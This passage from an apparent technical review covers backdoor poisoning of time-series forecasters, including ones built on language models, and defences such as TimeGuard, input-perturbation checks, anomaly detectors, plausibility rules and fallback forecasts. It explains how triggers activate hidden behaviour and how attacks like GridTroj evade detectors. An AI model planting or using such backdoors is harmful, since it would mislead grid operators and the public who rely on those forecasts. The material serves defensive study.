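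In the neighbourhood test, the distance between two windows is 1 − r, where r is their weighted correlation. Each reading has the weight exp(−d² / 8), where d is its distance in time steps from the boundary between context and continuation. The weight is 1 at the boundary, about 0.61 two steps away and about 0.01 six steps away, which concentrates the comparison on the end of the trigger and the start of the target pattern. A window's score is its average distance from its 20 or 32 nearest neighbours. If its average correlation with them is 0.98, the score is 0.02, which is suspiciously low if most windows score around 0.25.

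The last step combines this distance with the training loss. Suppose a channel has 10,000 windows and the pool is due to reach 40% of them. With the smaller of the two settings the researchers tried, TimeGuard selects the 5,000 most distinctive windows, then admits the 4,000 of those that the model forecasts best. A poisoned window with a low loss should fail the first selection because it looks too much like other poisoned windows.

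On PEMS03, TimeGuard raised BackTime's attack error from 14.2 to 39.3, while the clean error rose from 17.6 to 18.0. TimeGuard used at most half of the windows in each channel, but windows overlap, so leaving one out often loses little information.

Nguyen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. When they trusted or rejected whole windows instead of single channels, the attack error fell to 14.9, hardly better than no defence. When they expanded the pool by training loss alone, the attack error was 22.9 and the clean error rose to 20.1. Removing both starting tests made little difference, with an attack error of 38.6. The backward forecaster is the most original part of the method, but most of the protection seems to come from treating channels separately and checking for near-duplicates as the pool grows.

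### Scoring a defence

To penalise defences that make all forecasts worse, Nguyen and colleagues combine both errors in one score:

score = (1 + max(0, 1 − A₀/A) − max(0, 1 − C₀/C)) / 2

A₀ and C₀ are the attack and clean errors without a defence, and A and C are the same errors with it. A defence that changes neither error scores 0.5, and one that doubles the attack error without changing the clean error scores 0.75.

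Under the BackTime attack on PEMS03, TimeGuard scored about 0.81, PDB 0.64 and fine-tuning 0.59. TimeGuard's score is (1 + 0.639 − 0.024) / 2, where 0.639 is 1 − 14.201/39.303 and 0.024 is 1 − 17.607/18.048.

The advantage almost disappears on the transformer data, ETTm1. Under the BackTime attack, TimeGuard scored 0.652 and PDB 0.648, with attack errors of 1.44 and 1.42. Both raised the clean error by about 14%, so the study's headline claim that TimeGuard keeps clean performance within 5% doesn't hold there. However, PDB had clean data and a known trigger length, which TimeGuard lacked.

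Plain fine-tuning sometimes did better than TimeGuard, as measured by attack error, where higher is better for the defense. On FEDformer under BackTime, fine-tuning reached an attack error of 1.70 on ETTm1, compared with TimeGuard's 1.30, and 69.5 on weather data, compared with 43.2. TimeGuard is the most consistent method in the study, but it may not always be the best choice for an operator with reliable clean records.

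### Far from the target, but not necessarily accurate

A forecast with a high attack error is far from the attacker's target, but it may also be far from the true value. Suppose a substation's true load will be 58 megawatts and the attacker's target is 77. A correct forecast is 19 megawatts from the target. A forecast of 20 megawatts is 57 from the target, so it gets a much higher attack error and a better score, even though it is 38 megawatts below the true load.

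This may have happened in the fixed-trigger tests on PEMS03, where TimeGuard's average attack error was 104.7. Lin and colleagues measured how far a clean model's ordinary forecasts were from their target pattern on the same dataset, and the average was only 35.6. They used a slightly different set of forecasters, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the large gap suggests that many of TimeGuard's forecasts missed the actual traffic as well as the target. The trigger itself could be responsible, because false readings at the end of the context can mislead a clean model too. Under BackTime, TimeGuard's attack error was 39.3, which is much closer to what an accurate forecast would produce.

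Xiang and colleagues' removal rate is easier to interpret because its reference point is a clean model, but it also measures only distance from the target. For an operator, the most useful figure would be the error against actual outcomes when a trigger is present. Nguyen and colleagues don't include this among their main measures, though they show an example in which TimeGuard partly recovers the real trend despite the trigger.

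### Tests on larger models and other attacks

Nguyen and colleagues also tested what they call foundation models. These were versions of AutoTimes, the forecaster built on a pretrained language model, and did not include Chronos, TimesFM or Moirai.

| Language model in AutoTimes | Attack error, no defence | Attack error, TimeGuard | Clean error, no defence | Clean error, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
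| GPT-2 | 6.2 | 32.0 | 21.0 | 21.8 |
| OPT-1.3B | 6.2 | 33.9 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 6.0 | 32.8 | 21.0 | 21.4 |

With LLaMA-7B, training took 19.5 hours instead of 13.6. The results suggest that TimeGuard can work with a large network. But the poison was in the traffic data, not the pretrained weights, so the test doesn't show whether TimeGuard could remove a backdoor from those weights.

The BadTime test has a similar limitation. The researchers first ran the attack to obtain its trigger, then poisoned the data with it and let the defender train the model. BadTime assumes that the attacker runs the training, and such an attacker would have no reason to use TimeGuard. In the test, TimeGuard raised the average attack error from 20.9 to 38.1 and lowered the clean error from 21.7 to 19.3, while PDB reached nearly the same attack error, 37.9.

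The simulated attacker made poisoned windows both less alike and easier to reconstruct backwards, to get past both of TimeGuard's tests. The average attack error with TimeGuard then fell from 39.3 to 30.6, still about twice the error of the undefended model. TimeGuard also helped when the attacker poisoned every channel, raising the attack error from 13.0 to 25.3, even though its channel-by-channel approach then had no clean channels to use.

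Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that defence is harder when the trigger and target resemble common patterns, such as a steady rise. Removing every window with such a pattern discards useful training examples, but keeping them may preserve the backdoor. Load data contains many repeated shapes, such as the morning rise on working days, so the neighbourhood test might also reject many of the windows that matter most for training a load forecaster.

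TimeGuard slightly increases forecasting error when there is no attack. When trained on clean PEMS03 data, the three forecasters had an average error of 17.6 without TimeGuard and 17.9 with it, though FEDformer's error rose by about 6%. Training on the poisoned version took 1.58 times as long with TimeGuard.

### Who can use these methods

TimeGuard helps organisations that run the training themselves. A grid company that trains a load forecaster on public or purchased data could use it without knowing whether anyone has tampered with the data. The developer of a foundation model could also use it in principle, but it might require too much computation. On a traffic dataset with 2,352 sensors and about 82 million readings, TimeGuard increased average training time from 1.8 to 6.2 hours. The *EIDOS* pretraining collection is about 2,000 times larger, and the number of possible comparisons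 between windows grows with the square of the number of windows.

An operator who receives finished weights can't exclude windows from the original training data, so TimeGuard helps only if the supplier ran it. The operator couldn't prove that from the weights alone. The same applies when a spacecraft operator pays a subcontractor to update a model.

For someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model, TimeGuard could reduce the risk that poisoned local data adds a new backdoor, but its selection of windows does not target one already in the weights. To remove an existing backdoor, the operator would have to rely on the side effects of fine-tuning or on a repair such as fine-pruning, preferably with much more clean data than the 5% used in the TimeGuard study. Comparing the model's responses to suspicious patterns before and after fine-tuning or repair could show whether a known trigger had weakened,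 but it would not test triggers that nobody has found.

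## Monitoring inputs and forecasts in operation

A backdoor that survives audits and fine-tuning has no effect until its trigger reaches the model. The trigger and the false forecast both pass through the operator's own systems, which gives the operator a last chance to detect either one. Operators can use four kinds of check.

| Check | What it looks for | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection on incoming data | Readings that don't fit a channel's normal behaviour | The trigger looks unusual |
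| Perturbing the input | A forecast that responds oddly when the readings change | Triggered and ordinary inputs respond differently |
| Plausibility rules | Readings or forecasts that break a physical limit | The false values are impossible, not merely wrong |
| Comparison with another forecaster | A forecast that a second model doesn't share | The second model is fairly accurate and lacks the backdoor |

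### Poisoned records and live triggers

A detector that struggles to find poisoned training data will probably do worse at finding triggers in live data. A developer screening training data can spend weeks searching the whole record for recurring patterns, and that record contains the attacker's target patterns as well as the triggers. An operator monitoring live data can also examine the forecast, but the input contains only the trigger, which may appear just once, and the operator must decide whether it is there before using the forecast.

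Lin and colleagues ran two detectors, GDN and USAD, on their poisoned training data. GDN learns how channels normally move together and flags departures from that. USAD learns to compress and rebuild normal data, and flags whatever it rebuilds badly. Both learned from clean data from the same source, which a developer may not have. Across five datasets, GDN's AUC was between 0.53 and 0.65 and USAD's between 0.50 and 0.54. USAD's F1 score was zero on four of the datasets, meaning it correctly flagged practically nothing at the chosen threshold. The researchers had limited the size of the triggers and made them fluctuate like ordinary noise.

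*Mind the Intention* runs the same kind of test on data from solar panels, wind turbines and other small sources on a distribution grid. It compares its own attack, GridTroj, with BackTime, BadTime and CODP, a cruder attack that multiplies values by a fixed factor and poisons half of the training samples. The detectors are USAD and FCVAE, both of which work by rebuilding their input. The table gives the detectors' AUCs.

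| Attack | USAD | FCVAE |
|---|---|---|
| GridTroj | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| BadTime | 0.523 | 0.606 |
| BackTime | 0.660 | 0.728 |
| CODP | 0.782 | 0.821 |

The paper describes the test material only as poisoned data, so the detectors' input probably included target patterns as well as triggers. These figures therefore reflect performance in data screening more closely than in live monitoring.

USAD did better against BackTime here than on any of Lin and colleagues' datasets. Solar and wind output follow strict daily and physical patterns that an artificial bump easily breaks, whereas road traffic is more irregular. GridTroj builds its target patterns from stretches of real historical data, so a detector that has learned normal behaviour is unlikely to flag them.

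### Foundation models as detectors

A time-series foundation model can also detect anomalies. It forecasts the next reading, and the operator treats a large error as a warning. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) tested this with TimesFM on simulated systems whose sensor readings an attacker could falsify.

Their detector first collects readings to fill the context window. It then compares forecasts with actual readings over a period known to be clean, to learn how large the errors usually are and which sensors tend to err together. After that, it calculates

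g = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

at every step. Here r lists the forecast errors for all sensors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors from the clean period. The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold. If the sensors' errors are unrelated, g is the sum of the squared errors, each measured in standard deviations. With three sensors and a planned false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the threshold is 12.84. Errors of 2, 2 and 2.5 standard deviations give 4 + 4 + 6.25 = 14.25 and raise an alarm, although none of them would do so alone in a one-sensor detector with the same false-alarm rate.

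The first test used three sensors on a weight attached to a spring. In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine readings and plays them back in a loop while the real system does something else. The replay began at step 71. TimesFM raised alarms continuously from step 91, while a conventional detector that used the system's equations raised them only from step 91 to step 93. The researchers also designed attacks that the conventional detector could not distinguish from noise, and TimesFM detected those too. It had similar success on a simulated power grid with 34 measurements, though its false-alarm rate there was somewhat higher than planned, which Anand and colleagues attribute to too short a clean period.

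Most of the simulated attackers did not know that the operator was using TimesFM to detect attacks. An attacker that could query the detector and tried to evade it shifted the operator's estimate of the system's state by only 0.007, compared with 0.637 for one that ignored TimesFM. This result comes from ten trials with one sensor and 20 rounds of refinement, so a more persistent attacker might shift the estimate further.

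None of these tests involved a backdoor, which would make the detector's task harder. Without a backdoor, an attacker must falsify readings by a large amount to cause much damage, and large changes are easier to detect. A backdoor can turn a small trigger into a large false forecast. If an operator uses the same TimesFM weights for forecasting and monitoring, a backdoor in them could in principle affect both.

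Broader tests of foundation models as anomaly detectors are less encouraging. Zhu, Carpentier and Verbeke (2026), in *When Foundation Models Are One-Liners*, tested five families, including Chronos and TimesFM, in several sizes and with different context lengths. None performed significantly differently from two methods that each fit in a line of code, the variance of the last few readings and the squared difference between successive readings. For load readings of 50, 51, 50 and 58 megawatts, the squared differences are 1, 1 and 64, so the jump is obvious without a model.

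The reason seems to be that these models forecast abnormal data too well. Error-based detection relies on abnormal data being harder to forecast than normal data, but a model trained on a wide variety of series has learned many odd shapes too. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Normality Constraint Learning*, found that foundation models' errors were often small on anomalies as well as on normal data. They propose leaving the model's weights unchanged and adding a small module that learns from a few normal stretches of the operator's series. The module pulls the model's internal features towards the patterns in those stretches, which increases errors on abnormal data. This improved detection for several kinds of foundation model. It could plausibly help with triggers that are common elsewhere but not on the operator's own grid.

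The results also depend on the task. *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Oil and Gas Drilling* (2026) reports that Chronos-2 had the best F1 score on two drilling problems, ahead of small neural networks, but that the size of the gain varied.

Anand and colleagues' success doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding. Anand and colleagues used simulated systems that were regular and had well-behaved noise, and they compared their results with those of detectors that knew the equations, not with those of one-line methods. A one-line method might have caught some of the same attacks. An operator should therefore try squared differences first and adopt a foundation model only if it catches more test patterns at the same false-alarm rate.

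### Perturbing the input

A second approach tests how the model responds to the readings, rather than whether they look normal. It comes from image classification, where a strong trigger produces the same label whatever else is in the picture, so an unusually stable label is a sign of a trigger. If a model labels every picture with a red square "dog", it will usually still do so when someone blends in another picture, while an ordinary picture's label will change.

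In the TimeGuard study, Nguyen and colleagues adapted three such methods to forecasting:

- STRIP blends the input with 100 clean windows, one at a time, and measures how much the forecasts vary. Low variation is suspicious.
- TeCo damages the input in four ways, by adding noise, blanking out late readings, shuffling short stretches and smoothing. It flags inputs whose forecasts tolerate some kinds of damage much better than others.
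- IBD-PSC changes the model instead of the input. It scales up some of the values in the last layers and flags inputs whose forecasts barely change.

This test used live triggers, unlike the tests on training data. The table gives the AUC against BackTime, averaged over three forecasters, and the time taken to process 200 inputs. Without any check, the models took 2.5 seconds.

| Method | PEMS03 (traffic) | Weather | ETTm1 (transformers) | Time, 200 PEMS03 inputs |
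|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.501 | 0.497 | 0.477 | 278 seconds |
| TeCo | 0.478 | 0.547 | 0.524 | 38 seconds |
| IBD-PSC | 0.486 | 0.390 | 0.486 | 10 seconds |

All three perform close to chance, even though the researchers tuned settings such as STRIP's blending strength. They attribute this to the same dilution across channels that weakened the training defences.

Another probable reason is that BackTime's target pattern starts from the last reading before the trigger, so the forecast moves with the input even when the backdoor is working. Blending can also distort a small trigger until it no longer activates the backdoor.

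Some of the AUCs were well below 0.5. Against a fixed random trigger on the weather data, STRIP's AUC was 0.300, so triggered inputs usually produced more varied forecasts than clean ones, possibly because some blends activated the backdoor and others did not. Reversing the score would raise the AUC to 0.70 in this case but lower it from 0.589 to 0.411 for another attack on the same data. An operator who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether to reverse the score.

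STRIP adds about 1.4 seconds per input, which Nguyen and colleagues consider impractical for real-time forecasting. Whether it is depends on how often the operator forecasts and for how many series. The delay hardly matters for one forecast every 15 minutes. With 5,000 separate models, STRIP would take nearly two hours on the same hardware, and a large foundation model would take longer still. The low AUC is the bigger problem, because more computing power would not fix it.

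A more local test might work better. The operator could replace a few hours of readings in one channel with typical values, run the model again, and look for a large change confined to part of the forecast. This avoids averaging over channels, but it needs many runs to cover a long context window. It could also miss a trigger with several parts, such as the BadTime triggers of Xiang and colleagues. None of these studies evaluated such a test.

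### Physical plausibility rules

Engineers know many rules that forecasts for their systems must obey. Solar panels produce nothing at night. A wind turbine's output must roughly match the wind speed. The loads on a substation's feeders should add up to the substation's load, apart from losses. A program can check such rules in a fraction of a second, without training data, and report exactly which one a forecast broke.

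*Mind the Intention* reports that physical checks could expose BackTime and BadTime on its grid data. Those attacks sometimes produced positive solar output at night, or wind power that did not match the wind speed. Their target patterns are simple shapes unrelated to what the channel measures. The checks found almost nothing wrong with GridTroj. The paper doesn't give the share of attacks that each rule caught, so the result shows only that such rules can work.

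A rule can catch impossible values, but most false forecasts could fall within the possible range. For example, a solar park might produce at most 7 megawatts at three in the afternoon under a clear sky. If the correct forecast on a cloudy day is 3 megawatts and a backdoored model forecasts 6, the false value passes a rule that allows anything from 0 to 7. A tighter rule would use the weather forecast to estimate output under cloud, but it would then be a second forecaster with its own errors.

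Stricter rules check several forecasts against each other. If a backdoor adds 20 megawatts to one feeder's forecast but leaves the substation's unchanged, the feeder forecasts no longer add up to the substation's. Such rules can catch attacks that alter only some channels, as many do. The tolerance has to be wide enough for ordinary forecast errors, and the substation's forecast has to be made separately, because the totals will always match if the operator calculates it by adding up the feeder forecasts.

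Operators can apply the same rules to incoming readings. A positive solar reading at midnight could be part of a trigger, but it is much more likely to come from a faulty meter. In either case, the operator should examine it before passing it to the model.

### How many false alarms an operator can expect

An operator who forecasts one series every 15 minutes makes 96 forecasts a day. A check that wrongly flags 1% of them raises an average of 0.96 false alarms a day, or about 350 a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or about 62%. With 1,000 substations, each with its own check, there would be an average of 960 false alarms a day.

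Real triggers should be very rare. Suppose an attacker uses a trigger once a year and the check has an 80% chance of catching it, which is far better than anything measured so far on live triggers. The check would then average 0.8 true alarms and 350 false ones a year, so each alarm would have about a 0.2% chance of being real. Staff who investigate hundreds of false alarms will soon stop investigating them.

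The operator can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but the detector will then miss more triggers. To get one false alarm a month, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.035%. The next table converts AUC into detection rates, assuming that the scores of clean and triggered inputs follow normal distributions with equal variance.

| AUC | Triggers caught with one false alarm a day | Triggers caught with one false alarm a month |
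|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.6% | 0.07% |
| 0.66 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.73 | 7% | 0.6% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 14% |

The best AUC that any of the adapted methods achieved against BackTime's live triggers was about 0.55, and the results for BackTime on poisoned grid data were 0.66 and 0.73. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, but a detector at these levels is of little practical use.

False alarms tend to come in bursts, because successive context windows share nearly all their readings and one odd value can affect many forecasts. If each burst lasts eight forecasts, an operator with a 1% false-alarm rate will see a burst about every eight days instead of an alarm every day. It makes sense to group the alarms and investigate each burst once.

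The actual false-alarm rate may also differ from the planned one. In Anand and colleagues' test with the spring, the conventional detector was supposed to raise false alarms 0.5% of the time but did so 2.8% of the time. At 96 forecasts a day, that means nearly three false alarms a day instead of one every two days. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, propose a score that the operator can read directly as a false-alarm rate. In its simplest form, the score is roughly the share of past errors that were at least as large as the current one. If 10 out of 1,000 were, the score is about 0.01. Their method weights some past errors more than others and adjusts the weights as new data arrives. It makes the threshold easier to choose but doesn't by itself make triggers easier to distinguish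 from normal data.

Combining checks involves a similar compromise. An operator who runs four independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, and responds to any alarm will get nearly four false alarms a day. Responding only when two particular checks agree would cut this to three or four a year, but if each check catches 80% of triggers, both would catch only 64%. In practice the checks are not independent, because a public holiday or a storm can set off several at once.

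### Comparing two forecasters

The last check compares the model's forecast with one from another method. A very simple method predicts that the load at six this evening will equal the load at six on the same day last week. It doesn't use today's data, so a trigger in the latest readings can't affect it. Because a statistical regression uses recent load and temperature, false readings will shift its forecast somewhat, but it has no planted response to a particular shape in the data.

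The operator has to compare the two forecasts separately for each channel and time step. Suppose they usually differ by 4 megawatts, and a backdoor adds a false peak of 20 megawatts to 8 of the 96 steps. The peak raises the average gap by at most about 1.7 megawatts, which nobody would notice, but on those 8 steps it is five times the usual gap. The check also has to cover the whole horizon, because delayed attacks like the one in *Beyond Immediate Activation* can take effect late in the forecast.

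Checking every step adds false alarms. A forecast with ten channels and 96 steps has 960 gaps, so a 1% threshold on each gap would flag about ten per forecast. The operator should instead record the largest gap in each past forecast, measured relative to what is normal for that channel and hour, and set the threshold so that only 1% of these largest gaps exceeded it.

The comparison's ability to detect false peaks depends on the accuracy of the two forecasters. If their errors are unrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 4 megawatts, the difference between their forecasts has a standard deviation of 5 megawatts. With a threshold of three standard deviations, or 15 megawatts, a false peak of 20 megawatts would usually be flagged and one of 10 megawatts usually would not. A more accurate second forecaster would reveal smaller peaks.

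Disagreement between the pretrained model and the simple forecaster is most informative when it is confined to a few steps or channels on an ordinary working day, when the simple forecaster has a good record. It is much less informative during a storm, on a holiday or after a new spacecraft manoeuvre, because the operator chose the pretrained model to do better in such conditions, and it can only do better by disagreeing. If a gap looks suspicious, the operator can replace the unusual readings with typical values and run both forecasters again. If the pretrained model's peak disappears and the simple forecast hardly changes, those readings probably caused the peak, though an adversarial perturbation could produce the same result in a clean model.

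Agreement between two forecasters is reassuring only if the second is unlikely to have the same backdoor. Lin and colleagues trained three forecasters on the same poisoned traffic data, and all three acquired the backdoor. An operator who compared two of them might have seen the same false peak in both and taken it as confirmation. Foundation models with overlapping training data can also share a backdoor.

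A shared base model is a worse problem. If Amazon's original Chronos-2 weights contained a backdoor, it could survive in two fine-tuned versions with different names and publishers, or in a converted or compressed copy. Lineage tests can't reveal a backdoor, but they can show that two supposedly independent models have a common ancestor.

Software that runs several forecasters and combines them, as OpenSTEF 4.0 can, should compare the individual forecasts before calculating their weighted average. If one of four equally weighted models adds a false peak of 20 megawatts to its forecast, the combined forecast rises by only 5 megawatts. Averaging therefore reduces the harm but also makes the attack harder to detect.

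Copying last week's load is a crude forecasting method, but it has no trained weights in which anyone could plant a backdoor. A regression trained on the operator's own archive is more accurate and nearly as independent, unless the archive comes from the same supplier as the pretrained model's data. Both methods are still vulnerable to falsified meter readings. If all the forecasts use the same false data, they may agree and still be wrong.

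## From a false forecast to an operational decision

A false forecast does harm only through the decisions that people or software base on it. If a backdoor shifts a load forecast by 20 megawatts, the harm may range from none to very large, depending on what the operator does with the forecast and what staff can still change once the real load appears.

### How a forecast becomes a schedule

Grid operators can pass a forecast to an optimiser, a program that searches for the cheapest schedule within the network's limits. The schedule sets when to charge a battery, which generators to start, how to adjust voltages and how much power to buy. Actual demand and weather then differ from the forecast, and operators correct what they can.

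The optimiser picks the schedule u that minimises the cost C(u, ŷ), where ŷ is the forecast. The operator then pays C(u, y), where y is the actual outcome. The cost of the forecast error is C(u, y) minus the lowest cost possible for y.

This cost can vary widely between forecasts with the same average error. In an invented example, a utility buys power a day ahead at €50 per megawatt-hour. If it buys too little, it pays €60 for the missing power in the first three hours and €400 in the fourth, the evening peak. If it buys too much, it sells the surplus for €40.

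| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Average error | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual load (MW) | 50 | 54 | 58 | 60 | | |
| Forecast A | 42 | 54 | 58 | 60 | 2 | €80 |
| Forecast B | 50 | 54 | 58 | 52 | 2 | €2,800 |
| Forecast C | 50 | 54 | 58 | 68 | 2 | €80 |
| Forecast D | 48 | 52 | 56 | 58 | 2 | €760 |

Forecast B costs 35 times as much as A because its error falls in the hour when replacement power is expensive. Forecast C has an error of the same size in the same hour but in the opposite direction, and it costs little. An operator who compared these forecasts by mean absolute error would rate them equal.

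Some forecast errors do no harm because they don't change the decision. If a grid transformer's best setting is the same for any solar output between 2 and 5 megawatts, a false forecast of 5 instead of 2 doesn't change the setting. Other errors matter because they stop staff from acting. Alliander calls on flexible customers when it forecasts an overload, so if a false forecast hid the peak, staff might not call on them.

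### GridTroj on simulated networks

The best evidence on operational harm comes from *Mind the Intention*, the June 2026 study in which two anomaly detectors almost entirely missed the GridTroj attack. Like BackTime, GridTroj poisons training data, but its false forecasts are evaluated by their effect on the operator's schedule, while BackTime's only have to reproduce a fixed shape.

The researchers used four standard test networks with 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses. A bus is a point where lines, loads or generators connect. They trained a forecaster called PatchTST to read between one and seven days of quarter-hourly data and forecast the next day's output from solar panels and other small sources. An optimiser turned the forecast into a schedule, and they then ran that schedule against the real data. They did this for three tasks, with 200 scenarios for each task on each network:

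- Voltage control adjusts transformers and other equipment to reduce losses and keep voltages within 5% of their normal level.
- Economic dispatch schedules batteries, power purchases and network switches at the lowest cost.
- The combined task includes all of this equipment and adds the charging of electric vehicles.

The gap in the table is the relative distance from the best possible result, averaged over the four networks. The last column gives the share of voltages outside the permitted range in the voltage-control task.

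| | Gap, voltage control | Gap, economic dispatch | Gap, combined task | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.110 | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.12% |
| Altered live inputs, no backdoor | 0.289 | 0.103 | 0.140 | 0.39% |
| BackTime | 0.462 | 0.133 | 0.172 | 0.43% |
| BadTime | 0.599 | 0.150 | 0.199 | 0.58% |
| GridTroj | 0.873 | 0.185 | 0.278 | 0.80% |

On the combined task, the total for the clean model's schedule was about 3.1% higher than for the best possible schedule, and the total for GridTroj's was about 27.8% higher. These totals include both monetary costs and penalties for poor voltage and unmet charging needs, and the researchers chose the penalties' weights.

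Voltage violations are rare in every row. On the 33-bus network, GridTroj raised their rate from 0.28% to 1.14%. If the study counted every bus in every quarter-hour, that is an increase from about 9 to about 36 of the day's 3,168 values.

For each unit by which the forecast moved, GridTroj worsened the result 1.3 to 2 times as much as BackTime, depending on the task, so larger forecast errors alone don't explain its advantage. When the researchers removed the part of the attack that accounts for the grid task, the gap in the combined task fell to 0.177, almost the same as BackTime's. Nguyen and colleagues scored TimeGuard and competing defences on forecast error alone, so an operator can't tell from their results how much operational harm each defence would prevent.

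### One day on the 33-bus network

*Mind the Intention* follows one false forecast through the combined task on the 33-bus network. The backdoored model overstated the coming solar output, but two sets of decisions stayed the same. The main transformer remained at or near its highest setting for most of the day, and the capacitor banks, which support the voltage, still operated mainly around noon.

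The battery and charging schedules changed a great deal. The batteries charged too little beforehand and ran short, so the network had to buy power when prices were highest. In the evening, when many drivers wanted a fast charge, the operator had to reduce or interrupt charging.

If the operator could restrict charging at any moment, the false forecast led only to higher costs and dissatisfied drivers. Otherwise, the optimiser found no schedule that kept the network within its limits. The researchers describe this as a severe security failure, but the simulation doesn't show whether protective equipment would have disconnected some customers or whether a wider outage would have followed.

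### How far the results carry over

These results come from simulation, with forecasters the researchers trained themselves. Nobody has shown the same effect with a time-series foundation model or on a working grid. The simulation also fixes the charging plan and all stepwise equipment settings a day ahead. An operator that updates its schedule during the day could correct some of the damage.

The gap was smallest on the 123-bus network in all three tasks, which may mean that larger networks are less affected by a false forecast. However, the networks also differ in their equipment, and four networks are too few to show a trend.

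The gaps are for days when the trigger is present. An attacker who used GridTroj on one average day a year would raise the annual total in the combined task by less than 0.1%. For most operators, the main danger is therefore a single bad day rather than a steady loss of money.

GridTroj's attacker can also see the inputs and outputs of both the forecaster and the optimiser. Someone who publishes a general forecasting model for download wouldn't normally know a customer's network this well. BackTime's simple target pattern may be a better guide to what such an attacker could do, and it still produced a gap of 0.172 in the combined task.

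### Why the attacker needs live access

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears in the live readings. *Mind the Intention* argues that an attacker could realistically insert the trigger because consumers and outside vendors run many of the solar panels, batteries and chargers on a distribution network, and their devices and data links have known weaknesses. The paper assumes that each vendor can access only its own data.

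An attacker who can falsify live readings may not need a backdoor. In the combined task, altering the live inputs to a clean model produced a gap of 0.140, about half of GridTroj's. The comparison is rough because that attack targeted an LSTM, an older type of network that forecasts less accurately, so some of the gap probably comes from ordinary forecasting error. Zhang and colleagues' tests on foundation models also showed that an attacker can substantially shift the forecasts of some clean models.

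Because a small trigger is enough to activate it, a backdoor matters most when the attacker's live access is slight.

| Attacker's live access | Without a backdoor | With a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | No influence on the forecast | A false forecast only if the trigger occurs by itself |
| Control of one customer's equipment | Small but genuine changes in load | Possibly a false forecast, if the trigger is still recognisable in the operator's data |
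| Ability to alter several meters' data | Can steer some clean models | A more precise effect from a smaller change |
| Control of the schedule or the equipment | Direct harm | Little or no advantage |

If the trigger occurs naturally, such as a certain dip in demand, the attacker would not need access. However, the attacker could not control the timing, and the operator would be more likely to find the backdoor. If the pattern appears in one of every 10,000 context windows, a model that makes 96 forecasts a day will meet it about every 104 days. A test on two years of the operator's own records would include about seven cases. The operator would have to look at the worst forecasts individually to notice them.

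A customer with a battery or a large machine could also create a trigger physically, by changing the load on the network. Encrypting or signing the meter data offers no protection, because the meter records the change correctly. But other customers' demand tends to hide the pattern. A 1-megawatt battery changes the load at a 50-megawatt substation by only 2%, which is well within ordinary variation. The forecasting attacks described so far all insert their triggers into recorded data, so it is unknown how well a physical trigger would work.

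On a spacecraft, a manoeuvre or a sequence of telecommands could produce the trigger. An outsider who can send telecommands already has more direct ways to do harm, so the more realistic concern is a routine operation that happens to match the trigger.

### Safeguards that do not depend on detection

Since monitoring is likely to miss most triggers, an operator also needs ways to limit the harm from undetected false forecasts. These measures also protect against faulty meters and ordinary model errors, which makes them easier to justify.

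The most direct measure limits how far the pretrained model can move a decision. The operator calculates a simple forecast b, for example from last week's load, and replaces any pretrained forecast more than d away from b with the nearest value in that range. If b is 60 megawatts, d is 8 and a backdoored model forecasts 77, the operator plans for 68. If the real load is 58, the error is 10 megawatts instead of 19. The limit costs money when the pretrained model correctly forecasts a load outside the range. If the model correctly forecasts a load of 75 on a cold evening, the operator still plans for 68 and is 7 megawatts short, which costs €2,450 at the peak price in the earlier example. A wider limit on holidays and in extreme weather would reduce this cost but weaken the protection.

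Operators can also restrict the decision itself, for instance by requiring that a battery be at least half full by late afternoon whatever the forecast. This reduces trading revenue on days when the forecast is correct.

Reserves cover a shortage after it happens. Suppose the utility in the example can keep 8 megawatts ready for the evening hour for €120 a day, and pays €60 per megawatt-hour when it uses them. Its extra purchase cost under forecast B then falls from €2,800 to €80. The reserve pays for itself if shortages of this size happen at least once every 22 days, approximately. It costs €43,800 a year, so a backdoor used once a year would not justify it. But most operators already hold reserves for equipment failures and forecast errors, and these would cover at least part of the shortage from a false forecast. The ability to restrict vehicle charging in real time had a similar effect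 in the 33-bus case.

A fallback forecast lets the operator stop using the pretrained model without stopping work. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance by the US cybersecurity agency and partners in six other countries, recommends setting thresholds, such as poor performance, for returning to non-AI systems. If the model has a backdoor, a threshold on average error would probably be crossed too late, so staff should be able to switch on suspicion alone. The operator has to maintain the second system and practise using it.

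Introducing a model in stages limits the number of decisions at risk. CISA advises operators to test first on test infrastructure, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in production. After these tests, an operator could use the model at 20 of its 1,000 substations. A backdoor would then affect at most 2% of sites, but the other sites would get the better forecasts later. A trial without incidents is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, because an attacker can wait to trigger it.

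Human approval helps most with decisions that are rare, high-stakes and slow enough to review. CISA suggests passing an AI system's recommendations through an existing process for approving changes, and urges caution where the system controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before staff notice. Nobody can review 96 forecasts a day for each of 1,000 substations, so staff might review only the schedules that exceed a set limit. They also need to see what each forecast would lead to, because a reviewer may accept a plausible solar forecast but question a plan that leaves the batteries nearly empty at six in the evening.

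Staff approval takes time, and it becomes a weaker check as staff come to trust the system. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills staff need when it fails, and that false alarms distract them. It recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors. It also advises logging the system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, which would let investigators reconstruct a false forecast. The logs add storage costs and are another set of sensitive records to protect.

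### Official guidance and law

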